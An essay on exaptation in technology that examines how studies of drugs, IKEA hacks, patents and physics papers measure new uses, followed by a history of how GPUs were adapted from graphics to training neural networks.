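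Inventors also create new things by combining old parts, and each part may keep doing what it did before. A microwave oven combines a magnetron with a metal box and a door, but only the magnetron came from radar. The same French farmers mounted the hubs of old cartwheels horizontally to make the centers of rotating stiles, which let people through a fence. The hub still turns around an axle, but the wheel used to carry a load and now controls who enters a field. Whether this is an exaptation depends on whether the component in question is the hub or the wheel, so a claim of exaptation has to name the component.

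Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through many industries and supports many further inventions. An ordinary computer is an example. Its designers meant it to run programs they had not thought of, so running a new program on it is not an exaptation.

GPS, the satellite system for finding a receiver's position, is less straightforward. According to Andriani and Kaminska, it first guided bombs and later cars. They count this change as an exaptation, although the functionality is still finding a position, which is what the system is for. They also describe two uses with a different functionality. Volcanic ash alters GPS signals that pass through it, so scientists can use the signals to detect ash. Financial traders use the satellites' atomic clocks to time very fast trades. Detecting ash is the clearest exaptation of the three, because it exploits something that would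 otherwise be a disturbance. The trading case is weaker, because GPS already has to broadcast precise times for receivers to find their position. A general-purpose technology can therefore be exapted, but each use has to be examined separately.

### Four tests for a claimed exaptation

Four questions separate exaptation from these other kinds of change:

1. Was there an earlier function? This test comes from Gould and Vrba's distinction between a feature's present use and its origin, and Larson and colleagues explain why the answer is easier to find for technology. The magnetron passes because it served in radar. Coal tar fails because it began as waste, so its later uses make it a spandrel. Gould and Vrba would have called it an exaptation too, but keeping the two apart shows whether anyone had designed the component for a purpose.

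2. Was the new function outside the builders' aim? Cattani's definition requires that a company gained its knowledge without anticipating the later use. Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio apply a stricter rule to medicines and exclude any use that was already known when the drug entered the market. The stricter rule is easier to check against publications, but it would also exclude a use that the builders had heard of and ignored.

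3. Did the component serve the new function at first with little change? This follows from Levinthal's point that the technology itself hardly changes when it enters a new domain. The unmodified cake pans that customers buy as flying discs pass easily. Aniline does not, because Perkin had to turn it into another substance before it could dye anything.

4. Did enough users take it up to matter? This is Andriani and colleagues' criterion of demand, widened to include people who use something without buying it. A failure on this test does not prove that the component was unsuitable. Dew and Sarasvathy (2016), in *Exaptation and niche construction*, point out that a new technology may not create a market on its own, and that entrepreneurs often have to build one.

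People normally modify a component after finding a new use for it, a step called secondary adaptation. Andriani and Carignani describe a cycle in which a new functionality appears, usually by chance, and people deliberately select it and then adapt the component to it. Later redesign is therefore not evidence against exaptation. The third test should be applied to the radar magnetron that melted Spencer's candy bar in 1945, not the modified one that Raytheon put into an oven two years later.

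## How often new uses turn out to be exaptations

The magnetron and the steel drum are well known because their new uses were surprising. Nobody collects unsurprising new uses, so to estimate how often new uses are exaptations, researchers need a list compiled for another reason. Medicine has such lists because doctors need to know what each drug can treat.

### Later uses of 83 drugs

Andriani and colleagues used one of these lists for what they believe is the first measurement of exaptation in any industry. They studied 83 drugs with new active ingredients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1998 and 2000. The FDA approves each drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others, and these "off-label" prescriptions make up about 21% of the US total. DrugDex, a commercial database of both approved and off-label uses, listed 151 uses for which the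 drugs first entered the market and 430 that appeared later, up to 2013.

A drug's later use can be very close to its first, so Andriani and colleagues measured how far each drug had moved. They used the standard classification of diseases, a tree whose American version has 17 broad classes that branch into subclasses and then into individual diseases. Diseases in different classes are a large distance apart. Tolcapone, for example, entered the market for Parkinson's disease, which is in the nervous system class, and doctors later used it for depression, which is in the mental disorders class. Diseases in the same class but different subclasses are an intermediate distance apart. The researchers counted large and intermediate distances as exaptations, but not short ones. They also excluded 26 cases in which a publication had linked the drug to the disease before the drug entered the market.

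The tree can mislead because it groups diseases by body part and cause, not by what a drug does. A painkiller for cancer patients may end up among the cancer drugs. Two coders therefore read about each pair of uses, including how the drug acts in the body, and decided whether the new use was really different. They accepted 162 of the 224 exaptations identified with the tree, rejected the other 62 and added 20 that the tree had missed, for a total of 182. They confirmed most of the large jumps but only about a fifth of the intermediate ones. When they disagreed, they did more research until they reached a consensus. The manuscript does not report how often they disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much the verdicts depend on who is judging.

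Andriani and colleagues' main result, based on the coders' verdicts, was that about 42% of the 430 later uses were exaptations. The main table in the accepted manuscript lists 179 exaptations, but its ratios fit the coders' total of 182. Both totals round to 42%, the figure in the published article's abstract. The breakdown by year is less reliable. For drugs approved in 2000, the table lists 46 exaptations among 101 later uses, or 46%, but gives the percentage as 36%.

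The 42% is a share of later uses, not of drugs. Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues (2020) confuse the two in *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution*, where they describe the study as estimating that about 40% of drugs started as something else. Of the 83 drugs, 46 had no exaptations, and a few had so many that they raised the average to 2.2 per drug.

### Thalidomide and the radical new uses

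One drug had 45 exaptations, about a quarter of the total. It was presumably thalidomide, which Andriani and colleagues call the most extreme case in their data. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and left the market in 1962 because it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964 a doctor named Sheskin used it to sedate a terminally ill patient in unbearable pain from a complication of leprosy, and the complication disappeared. Doctors later used the drug against mouth ulcers and wasting in people with AIDS, against graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body, and against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers have found at least seven biochemical pathways behind these effects, and nobody had anticipated any of them.

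If all of thalidomide's later uses were among the 45, the exaptive share for the other 82 drugs is about 36% instead of 42%. If it also had some ordinary later uses, the share for the others is slightly higher. Thalidomide also had much more time to acquire new uses. It is in the sample because the FDA approved it in 1998, but Andriani and colleagues measured its later uses from its original role as a sedative, four decades earlier. However, more time does not seem to change the share much. For the drugs approved in 1998, the team compared the uses known in 2003 with those known in 2013. The number of later uses had grown by 20%, but the proportion of exaptations had hardly changed.

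The study also rated how much each later use changed medicine. A radical use was a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that doctors had previously treated badly or not at all. About 95% of the radical uses were exaptations. The group is small, with about 19 exaptations among 20 radical uses, as calculated from the manuscript's percentages. Seven of the 19 were uses of thalidomide, but the pattern does not depend on that drug, since without it about 12 of 13 radical uses would be exaptations.

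The two ratings are probably connected, although Andriani and colleagues say they are independent because one concerns the market a drug enters and the other concerns the drug's distance from its first use. Each drug already treats at least one disease, and diseases close to that one are less likely to be without a treatment. A drug is therefore more likely to be the first treatment for a disease that is far from its first use. The finding is good evidence that radical later uses tend to be far from the first use, but it does not show that exaptations tend to be radical, since only about 10% of them were.

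### Altered IKEA products

On the website IKEAHackers.net, people describe how they have modified IKEA products. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* analyzes 3,029 of these "hacks" from 2006 to 2019. One hack turned the Frosta, a four-legged stool, into a lower stool for children, which is an adaptation. Another turned it into a swing, which is an exaptation. By this standard, half of the hacks were exaptations.

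The researchers examined whether exaptations came more often from product-first or problem-first searches. In a product-first search, somebody has an old stool and wonders what else it could be. In a problem-first search, a parent needs a swing and looks for something that could serve as one. Problem-first hacks had a 55% chance of being exaptations, compared with 42% for product-first hacks, after adjustment for the product's price, weight, popularity and type. Writers on exaptation, however, had mostly described product-first cases, such as the microwave oven.

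The proposed explanation is functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual purpose. In NUS Computing's *Problem-first or product-first?*, Lim, one of the two researchers, blames this partly on marketing, since advertisements and showrooms present each product in one role. The article's example is the film *The Gods Must Be Crazy*, in which people in the Kalahari Desert find a Coke bottle that has fallen from an aeroplane. They have never seen a bottle, so they use it to crush roots, stretch snake skins and stamp circles on clothing. Better evidence comes from experiments, in which designers who see an example solution before they start work often copy its features even where these do not suit the task.

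The study did not measure functional fixedness directly, but the effect of experience fits the explanation. The gap between the two kinds of search was 14 percentage points among people posting their first hack. It was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among people who had posted one before, though few hacks came from this group. The gap was also smaller for products that can be taken apart into reusable pieces.

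Part of the gap may come from which hacks get posted on the website. People who can solve their problem with an ordinary IKEA product will buy it and have nothing to post. The problem-first hacks on the site therefore come mainly from people who could not find a suitable product and had to use something made for another purpose. The researchers include this lack of ready solutions in their own explanation. It could produce a gap even if nobody had functional fixedness.

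The hacks also suggest that exaptation needs less luck than the famous stories imply. The researchers searched the descriptions for language that signals an accident, such as "stumble" and "never imagined", and found it in 213 of the 1,514 exaptive hacks, or 14%. The true share of accidents may be higher, because people can describe an accident in other words or leave it out.

The weakest part of the study is its test for a change of function. A majority vote of at least three online workers decided, yes or no, whether each hack had changed the product's original intended use. Two workers agreed 70% of the time, but since about half of the hacks counted as exaptations, two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The instructions also defined a changed use loosely. One example was a kitchen countertop that becomes a tabletop in a home office, although it is a flat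 work surface in both rooms.

### Scores from patent citations

Most technologies have no list of later uses, so other researchers have turned to patents. Each patent cites earlier ones, and patent offices sort patents into classes by subject. A citation from a patent in a distant class may therefore be a sign of exaptation.

*Innovation through exaptation and its determinants* (Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing, 2016) examined 19,076 American patents from the first half of 1991 and the later patents that cited them up to the end of 1999. The US patent office gives every patent a main class and may add further classes for other applications. A patent's score is the share of its later citations that come from patents whose main class is not among the cited patent's classes. Citations from the further classes are left out because those classes may cover applications that people had already foreseen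 in 1991.

Inventions whose parts depended on one another to a moderate degree scored highest. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing argue that tightly connected parts are hard to separate and reuse, while very loosely connected ones follow design rules that limit what people can try. Patents with broad legal protection scored higher, although the two researchers had expected them to score lower because rivals would have less freedom to build on them.

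Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing call their score "exaptive potential" because a citation from another class does not prove that anybody gave the invention a new function. In their example, a 1938 magnetron patent is in a class for electric lamps and similar devices, and Spencer's 1950 microwave patent is in a class for food. But they acknowledge in an endnote that the two patents do not cite each other, so the score would have missed this well-known exaptation. They suggest that citation practices were not yet well established then.

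He, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Innovation beyond intention*, start from a new patent and look back at the ones it cites. They reason that an exaptation takes much the same technology into a different field, so they multiply two numbers:

$$\text{exaptation score}=\text{content similarity}\times\text{field distance}$$

To measure how similar two patents are in content, He and colleagues use a language model to turn each abstract into a list of 384 numbers, then compare the lists with a formula. They measure field distance from the patents' classification codes, which have four levels from broad to narrow. They calculate how much the codes overlap at each level, take the average and subtract it from 1.

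As an example with invented numbers, suppose a patent for an oven cites a patent for a radar tube, and each has one code. The codes match only at the broadest of the four levels, so the average overlap is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25 and the field distance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the content similarity is 0.6, the score is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The oven patent also cites an earlier oven patent, with a content similarity of 0.8 and a code that matches at three levels. The field distance for that citation is 0.25, and the score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The oven patent's highest score is 0.45 and its lowest is 0.20.

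He and colleagues calculated these scores for 3.4 million American patents from 1980 to 2010. The average highest score rose by 28% in computers and communications and by 39% in mechanical technology, with other fields in between. They take this as a sign that inventors increasingly use knowledge from other fields.

Longer citation lists are a simpler possible explanation. A patent that cites twenty others has more chances of a high score, and of a low one, than a patent that cites three. In the study's data, patents that cite more predecessors tend to have higher maximum scores and lower minimum scores. If patents came to cite more predecessors over the years, the average maximum score would rise even if inventors borrowed no more than before. He and colleagues also found a decline in the share of "exaptation-driven" patents, whose minimum score is above a threshold. Longer citation lists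 would produce that decline too.

The study also asked whether patents with high scores are more disruptive. Its measure of disruption depends on whether later patents cite the new patent alone or together with the ones it built on:

$$D=\frac{n_i-n_j}{n_i+n_j+n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later patents that cite only the new patent, $n_j$ the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and $n_k$ the number that cite only the predecessors. If these are 6, 2 and 2, the result is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that all these later patents cite only the new patent, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both it and its predecessors.

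He and colleagues found no clear relationship between the average highest score and average disruptiveness across 124 classes of patents. In a regression that adjusts for other features of each patent, the link is positive but tiny. A highest score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 0.001 more disruptiveness, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is statistically significant because the sample includes 3.4 million patents. The link with the lowest score is about six times as strong. However, patents with few citations tend to be more disruptive and to have higher lowest scores, and the regression does not adjust directly for the number of citations.

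One of the study's examples casts doubt on what the score measures. A Monsanto patent for a soybean variety has a highest score of 0.43, above the average of 0.37. The score comes from a cited patent that has an almost identical abstract but partly different classification codes, which does not suggest that the soybean acquired a new function. The patent for PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, has a highest score of only 0.33.

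### Physics papers that changed fields

Ferreira and colleagues applied a similar idea to science. They grouped the articles in the American Physical Society's journals from 1893 to 2017 into research areas by which articles cited one another. For each of the 200 most cited articles, they measured how evenly its citations in each year were spread across areas. The measure is 0 if all the citations come from one area and 1 if they are spread equally over several.

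An exaptation should be recognizable from how the spread changes over time. At first only the article's own area cites it, so the spread is close to 0. The spread rises when a second area takes up the article and falls again when that area comes to supply most of the citations. Philip Wallace's *The band theory of graphite*, from 1947, follows this pattern. Graphite consists of stacked layers of carbon atoms, and Wallace worked out how electrons move in a single layer as a first step towards understanding the whole material. He did not consider that a single layer might exist by itself. Such layers are now called graphene, and articles on graphene have cited his paper 613 times, compared with 33 citations from its original area.

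Ferreira and colleagues found ten other articles with similar patterns, but they present these as examples and do not estimate how common exaptation is in physics. It is also debatable whether Wallace's paper changed its function. Physicists still use it to describe electrons in a layer of carbon, as they always have, though the layer used to be a simplification of graphite and is now a material in its own right.

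### Change of function or distance between categories

The disease tree, the patent scores and the physics measure all detect when a technology moves from one category to another. But a technology can move and keep its function, as the mine pump did on ships, or change its function without leaving its category.

Of these studies, only the drug study checked distance against a direct judgment of function. The coders rejected more than a quarter of the exaptations that the tree found, and the tree missed 11% of the exaptations they accepted. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing say that a similar check on patents would require a detailed case study of every invention. Patent scores are therefore better evidence of how knowledge moves between fields than of how often technologies change function.

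The drug study also comes closest to meeting the four tests for exaptation. It establishes each drug's first use, excludes uses that were already in print and tracks a molecule that does not change. Many IKEA hacks fail the third test because the owner has cut up or rebuilt the product, and a single household has too few users to meet the fourth.

Only the drug and IKEA studies give a rate, and *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* remarks that its 50% is close to the 42% for drugs. The studies count such different things that this means little:

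| Study | What it counts | What counts as a new function | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriani and colleagues | Later uses in a drug database | Two coders agree that the use is different | Uses that the database missed or rated as ineffective |
| *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* | Hacks on a website | Most raters say that the intended use changed | Hacks that nobody posted |
| Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing | Citations from later patents | The later patent's main class is new | Uses without a patent or a citation |
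| He and colleagues | Citations to earlier patents | No cut-off for the basic score | Uses without a patent or a citation |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Citations of famous physics papers | A new research area takes over | Less famous papers, and citations from other journals |

The rate also depends on who makes the changes. The IKEA study cites earlier research by Riggs and von Hippel on 64 modifications to scientific instruments. Half of the modifications by users added a new capability, but fewer than 10% of those by manufacturers did. A sample of users will therefore give a higher rate than a sample of manufacturers, even for the same product.

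The choice of method matters just as much. For the same 430 drug uses, the rate is 52% according to the disease tree alone and 42% according to the coders, a larger difference than the one between the rates for drugs and furniture.

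## How graphics processors came to train neural networks

Nvidia's first GPU offered no practical way to train a neural network, but the company now designs its largest chips mainly for AI. Engineers changed the GPU several times in between, at first for games and scientific computing. Whether the GPU is an exaptation therefore depends on the generation of the chip and on what its designers knew at the time.

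### From wired-in steps to small programs

A 3D game builds its scenes from triangles, and drawing one takes two stages. The first works out where the triangle's corners appear on the screen and how much light falls on them. The second works out the color of each pixel inside the triangle. The earliest 3D cards for PCs did only the second stage and left the other to the CPU. Nvidia's GeForce 256, introduced in 1999, was the first chip to do both, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, an article by three people who have led research at Nvidia. It let games use more detailed shapes, and Nvidia called it a "graphics processing unit".

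The GeForce 256 placed each corner of a triangle on the screen by multiplying a four-by-four matrix by a column of four numbers. This was some of the arithmetic that a neural network needs, but programmers could not redirect it to other tasks because Nvidia had wired the steps into the chip in a fixed order. A game could change only the settings of those steps.

Game developers then wanted effects that the fixed steps could not produce. The film software behind *Jurassic Park* and *Toy Story* already used shaders to create such effects, but it did not have to finish each picture in a fraction of a second. Nvidia added programmable shaders for the corners of triangles with the GeForce 3 in 2001, and for pixels with the GeForce FX in 2002.

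Scientists could now write shaders that calculated something other than a color, and the speed of graphics processors gave them a good reason to try. In theory, a GeForce 6 could perform 108 billion operations per second, compared with 8 billion for a CPU of the same period. Davis's 2005 master's thesis, *Graphics Processing Unit Computation of Neural Networks*, gives a smaller gap, with 53 billion measured on one GeForce 6 card and a rated 12 billion for a Pentium 4. More than a dozen papers on non-graphics uses had appeared at two graphics conferences by the time Buck and Purcell described the basic methods in *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*.

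Precision also improved. Early graphics chips calculated with 8-bit numbers, which can distinguish 256 levels. That is enough for the amount of red in one dot on a screen, but a shader that performs many steps needs more because rounding errors build up. By 2005 the cards of ATI, Nvidia's main competitor, offered 24 bits and Nvidia's offered 32, and the eight extra bits proved decisive for training neural networks.

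### A network disguised as a picture

To use shaders for a scientific problem, programmers had to present it as a drawing. They supplied the data as textures, the images that games apply to flat surfaces to make them look like brick or skin. The program had the GPU draw a rectangle, a shader calculated each pixel, and the programmer read the finished picture back as a table of numbers. Davis warns that requesting item 1.5 of a list, which makes no sense in most programming languages, may return a blend of two neighboring items on a GPU, because graphics programs routinely blend the colors in a texture.

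Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used this method to find text in images. Their network classified the middle pixel of each 11-by-11-pixel square as text or not text. They put many squares in one texture and the network's weights in another. The GPU then drew a rectangle in which each pixel was the weighted sum for one square and one unit of the network. This took about a twentieth of the time a CPU needed. Creating the textures took nearly nine tenths of the GPU's time.

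Oh and Jung got that 20-fold gain from running a finished network on the GPU, not from training one. Part of the gain may also come from comparing the GPU with a slow CPU program. Davis knew of two earlier groups, including Oh and Jung, and complained that neither had published an optimized CPU program for comparison.

In 2005 *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, described how to do the training on a GPU too. Steinkraus and Simard worked at Microsoft, where training a handwriting recognizer could take three weeks or more. One of the three had already seen or taken part in several attempts to speed up learning with special hardware, which was usually expensive and unreliable, and became obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and the games market ensured that a faster one would soon replace it.

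They trained a two-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The weights stayed on the graphics card as textures. Each pixel of a texture holds four numbers, which in a game usually represent red, green, blue and transparency but here were four weights. To calculate a new table of numbers, the program drew a triangle but restricted the drawing to a rectangular window inside it, so the GPU filled in a rectangle of pixels. For each pixel, a shader looked up numbers in one or more textures, did some arithmetic and stored the result as the pixel's "color".

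Some training steps fitted this scheme easily. To subtract one list of numbers from another, the shader looked up the same position in two textures. Passing errors back through the network requires a table with its rows and columns swapped, so the shader swapped the horizontal and vertical coordinates before each lookup.

Weighted sums were harder because a GPU may draw pixels in any order, so a shader working on one pixel cannot read the result being calculated for another. Each pixel holds four numbers, so the shader can multiply four pairs and add the products within one pixel. A sum over the 784 dots of an MNIST image therefore starts as 196 partial sums in 196 pixels. The program has to finish that picture before drawing a smaller one, in which the shader reads several partial sums for each pixel and adds them. If it adds four per pixel, the 196 numbers shrink to 49, then 13, then 4,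 then 1, which takes four more drawings.

Each training step used about twenty shaders, some more than once. The GPU ran the whole sequence for every image because the weights changed after each one. Sending results back to the CPU was slow, so most data went from the CPU to the GPU, in groups of 1,000 images. The CPU also shifted and rotated the digits to produce extra training examples.

### Faster only for large networks

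Steinkraus and colleagues compared two graphics cards and Intel's library of optimized CPU routines with a basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. The table shows how many times faster than the basic program each one trained the network. Hidden units are the outputs of the first layer, which feed into the second.

| Hidden units | Intel's CPU library | Nvidia card (32-bit) | ATI card (24-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
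| 200 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1, but unusable |
| 600 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.9, but unusable |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.0, but unusable |

In the best usable result, a graphics card ran 3.3 times as fast as the basic program but only 1.5 times as fast as the optimized one. With 600 hidden units, the Nvidia card and the optimized CPU program were about equally fast, and with 200 the CPU program was faster. A small network does too little arithmetic with each number to make up for the time spent sending it to the card. Steinkraus and colleagues estimated that a network needed at least 300 hidden units to overcome this bottleneck.

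The ATI card was the fastest, but the networks it trained made about twice as many errors. Training consists of many tiny corrections to a network's weights, and the card's 24-bit numbers were too coarse to record them. The next number above 1 on the ATI card was about 1.000015, so if a weight was 1, adding a correction of 0.000005 gave a result that rounded back to 1. A thousand such corrections would leave the weight at 1 instead of raising it to 1.005. With 32 bits, the next number above 1 is about 1.0000001, so the corrections add up. Twenty-four bits were enough to run a finished network, which the ATI card did up to 3.4 times faster than the basic program, with identical results.

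Before they chose neural networks, Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out support vector machines, hidden Markov models, decision trees, nearest-neighbor methods, boosting and several kinds of search, because these methods needed to access memory too often. The computer scientist Sara Hooker later coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines.

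They also expected GPUs' advantage over CPUs to grow with each new generation, because GPU speeds were rising more quickly and the latest generation had doubled the speed of their program. They added that card manufacturers had a strong incentive to make GPUs more general-purpose. Both predictions proved correct, though the advantage was still modest a year later, when Simard worked with Chellapilla and Puri on convolutional networks.

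A convolutional network applies the same few weights to every part of an image. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) turns this into a matrix multiplication by copying out the overlapping parts of the image side by side. For example, take a row of four pixels with the values 3, 0, 4 and 1, and the weights 1 and 2. The overlapping pairs of pixels become the columns of a matrix:

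$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0 & 4\\ 0 & 4 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3 & 8 & 6\end{pmatrix}$$

The copying wastes memory, since the 0 and the 4 each appear twice, but it lets the computer use fast routines for multiplying matrices. On a CPU, this made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. A version written as pixel shaders was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster, so the GPU version was only about a third faster than the improved CPU code. Microsoft later received a patent on training such networks with pixel shaders, textures and repeated summing passes (Puri, 2010, *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units*), but by then programmers no longer had to work that way.

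### Brook and CUDA remove the disguise

Ian Buck, the second author of the 2005 paper, had worked at Stanford University on a way to program GPUs without thinking about triangles. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes an extension of the programming language C that let a programmer apply one short routine to a long stream of data. Brook's compiler translated such programs into shaders and textures. In tests on five tasks, Brook programs ran about as fast as GPU code written by hand and up to seven times faster than CPU code. One task was multiplying a matrix by a column of numbers, the main calculation in a layer of a neural network.

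Stanford researchers developed the programming language Brook for Merrimac, a planned supercomputer built around streams of data, and then adapted it to GPUs. The Stanford University Graphics Lab listed its goals as demonstrating general-purpose programming on GPUs, giving developers a useful tool and studying the stream approach itself, with no mention of neural networks.

Nvidia began preparing its hardware for this kind of work before either of the early neural-network papers appeared. In 2003 Bill Dally, who led the stream-processing project at Stanford, started advising the company on the design of the GeForce 8. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and developed CUDA there with many collaborators. The company launched the GeForce 8 and CUDA in 2006.

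The GeForce 8 used one kind of processor, the streaming multiprocessor, to run both vertex and pixel shaders. It could also run programs that did no drawing. Threads in the same group could exchange values through a small shared memory. Steinkraus and colleagues, whose hardware did not allow this, had needed repeated rendering passes to compute sums.

The 2005 paper on training neural networks already lists Nvidia as Buck's employer, so at least one of CUDA's main developers knew that a GPU could train them. This is not evidence that Nvidia built CUDA for that purpose. Nvidia had mostly scientists in mind as customers, and it made the next round of changes for them. The Fermi generation of 2010 corrected errors in its memory and could perform 750 billion double-precision operations per second, while the GeForce 8 could perform none. Double precision uses 64 bits per number, far more than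 a neural network needs.

Most of those scientists' programs were in FORTRAN and performed one step at a time, so a new chip and a new language were not enough to attract them. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois created a course on parallel programming, and their lecture notes became a textbook. Nvidia also paid for CUDA centers at many universities. It had to build the market for its new technology, as Dew and Sarasvathy say entrepreneurs often do.

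### From 13 times faster to AlexNet

Neural-network researchers soon switched to CUDA. Jung, who had helped to represent a text detector as a picture in 2004, co-wrote one of the first neural-network papers to use it, *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008). *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported much larger gains in training deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled images one layer at a time.

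Their design kept all the weights on the graphics card and sent images over in large batches, because the connection between CPU and GPU was slow. It split the work so that each group of threads could take one image, and each thread in the group could take a single number from it. On a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small processors, this was 12.9 times faster than a dual-core CPU for the smallest layer they tested and 72.6 times faster for the largest, which had 45 million weights. Processing a million examples with the largest layer took 29 minutes instead of almost 35 hours.

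Raina and colleagues used optimized CPU code for their comparison, so their figures are comparable to the factor of 1.5 from 2005, not the factor of 3.3. Their smallest layer had about 590,000 weights, and the largest network that Steinkraus and colleagues had trained had about 790,000. For networks of similar size, the GPU's advantage had grown from a factor of 1.5 to about 13 in four years. Faster chips account for only part of this increase. The earlier program corrected the weights after every image, but Raina and colleagues corrected them once for every 192 examples, which allowed the GPU to multiply large matrices.

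The advantage fell to about tenfold for a network in which each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, because the work then consisted of many small multiplications instead of a few large ones. The paper also cites a 2008 study that had trained support vector machines on a GPU. Steinkraus and colleagues had ruled that method out in 2005, so their list applied only to the chips of that time.

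Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland then showed how much speed alone could improve an old method. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) used plain networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and trained them with the standard procedure from the 1980s. The error rate on MNIST fell to 0.35%. The paper describes training such large networks on CPUs as next to impossible.

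*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that training one network took more than 10¹⁵ updates to individual weights, and that the GPU made up to 7.5 billion of them per second. At that rate, training takes at least 37 hours. The paper also reports that the GPU was more than 50 times faster than a CPU, so the same training on a CPU would have taken at least eleven weeks. The GPU's speed made it practical for researchers to train and compare several designs.

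The same group turned to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, described a GPU program for networks whose layers could easily be rearranged. It reported the best published results on two sets of object images, with error rates of 2.53% and 19.51%. In a traffic-sign contest that year, a combination of such networks had an error rate of 0.56%. That was half the human test subjects' rate and a sixth of the rate of the best method without neural networks, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Cireşan's co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber.

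AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned to label photographs from the large ImageNet collection, followed in 2012. Its training took five to six days on two GeForce 580 gaming cards in one computer, with the network split between them. It won the annual ImageNet contest by so much that most computer-vision researchers gave up designing feature detectors by hand. The cards belonged to Nvidia's Fermi generation, which the company had already adapted for scientific computing.

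Researchers were using GPUs for neural networks by 2004 at the latest, although an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes the method as one that emerged in 2012. AlexNet's contribution that year was a result that researchers outside the field of neural networks could not ignore. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told the magazine that the general-purpose GPU was "a key enabler" of the success of neural networks, whose core ideas were much older.

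*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* goes further and calls fast hardware the missing ingredient, arguing that the algorithms existed by the 1980s and large datasets by 2005. But ImageNet, one of the two datasets it names, was not published until 2009. Bryan Catanzaro, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, cited both faster computers and richer data in his comments to the magazine.

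### A thousand machines or three

In 2012 researchers at Google trained a network with more than a billion weights on still images from YouTube videos. Although the images had no labels, some of the network's units learned to respond to human faces and to cats. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated part of this work in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, using a network of 1.8 billion weights on hardware that any laboratory could buy.

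| | Google, 2012 | Coates and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 gaming GPUs |
| Training time | A few days | A couple of days |

Other accounts of this comparison give different numbers. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, for example, gives 16,000 CPUs and 48 GPUs. Google's figure was for CPU cores, and each CPU contains several. Coates and colleagues used three machines with four GPUs each, for a total of 12. Their full cluster had 16 machines and 64 GPUs, and they used it to train a network with 11 billion weights in about three days.

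The best unit in the 1.8-billion-weight network told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. Its accuracy for cats was 73%. The much larger network did slightly worse on both, at 87% and 69%. Coates and colleagues concluded that they had enough computing power to train networks larger than they yet knew how to use.

Besides buying GPUs, researchers at this stage still had to link their machines with fast connections and adapt their neural networks to the chips. A GPU could calculate the corrections for 250 million weights in a few thousandths of a second per image, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues therefore connected the machines with InfiniBand, a much faster kind of link from supercomputing. Their first program for the main calculation reached 300 billion operations per second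 on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the neural network's units into blocks, with every unit in a block receiving the same part of the image. This turned the calculation into a series of ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion operations per second.

### Chips redesigned for neural networks

Nvidia then began to adapt its chips to neural networks. It started with cuDNN, a software library of ready-made routines for deep learning that grew out of the work on the YouTube experiment. It then changed the hardware. Most neural networks do not need 32-bit precision, so Nvidia designed the Pascal generation of 2016 to do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers twice as fast as on 32-bit ones.

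The largest change came in 2017 with the Volta generation and its tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. A GPU must fetch and decode each instruction before doing the arithmetic, and the most complex arithmetic instruction on 2012 chips performed one multiplication and one addition on each pair of numbers. A single tensor-core instruction multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so the overhead of fetching and decoding the instruction hardly matters. Volta's tensor cores could perform 125 trillion operations per second.

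Tensor cores use 16-bit numbers only for the multiplications. They add up the products in 32 bits, which protects small amounts from being lost when they are added to a large total. Their use in training therefore doesn't contradict the 2005 finding by Steinkraus and colleagues that even 24 bits were too few.

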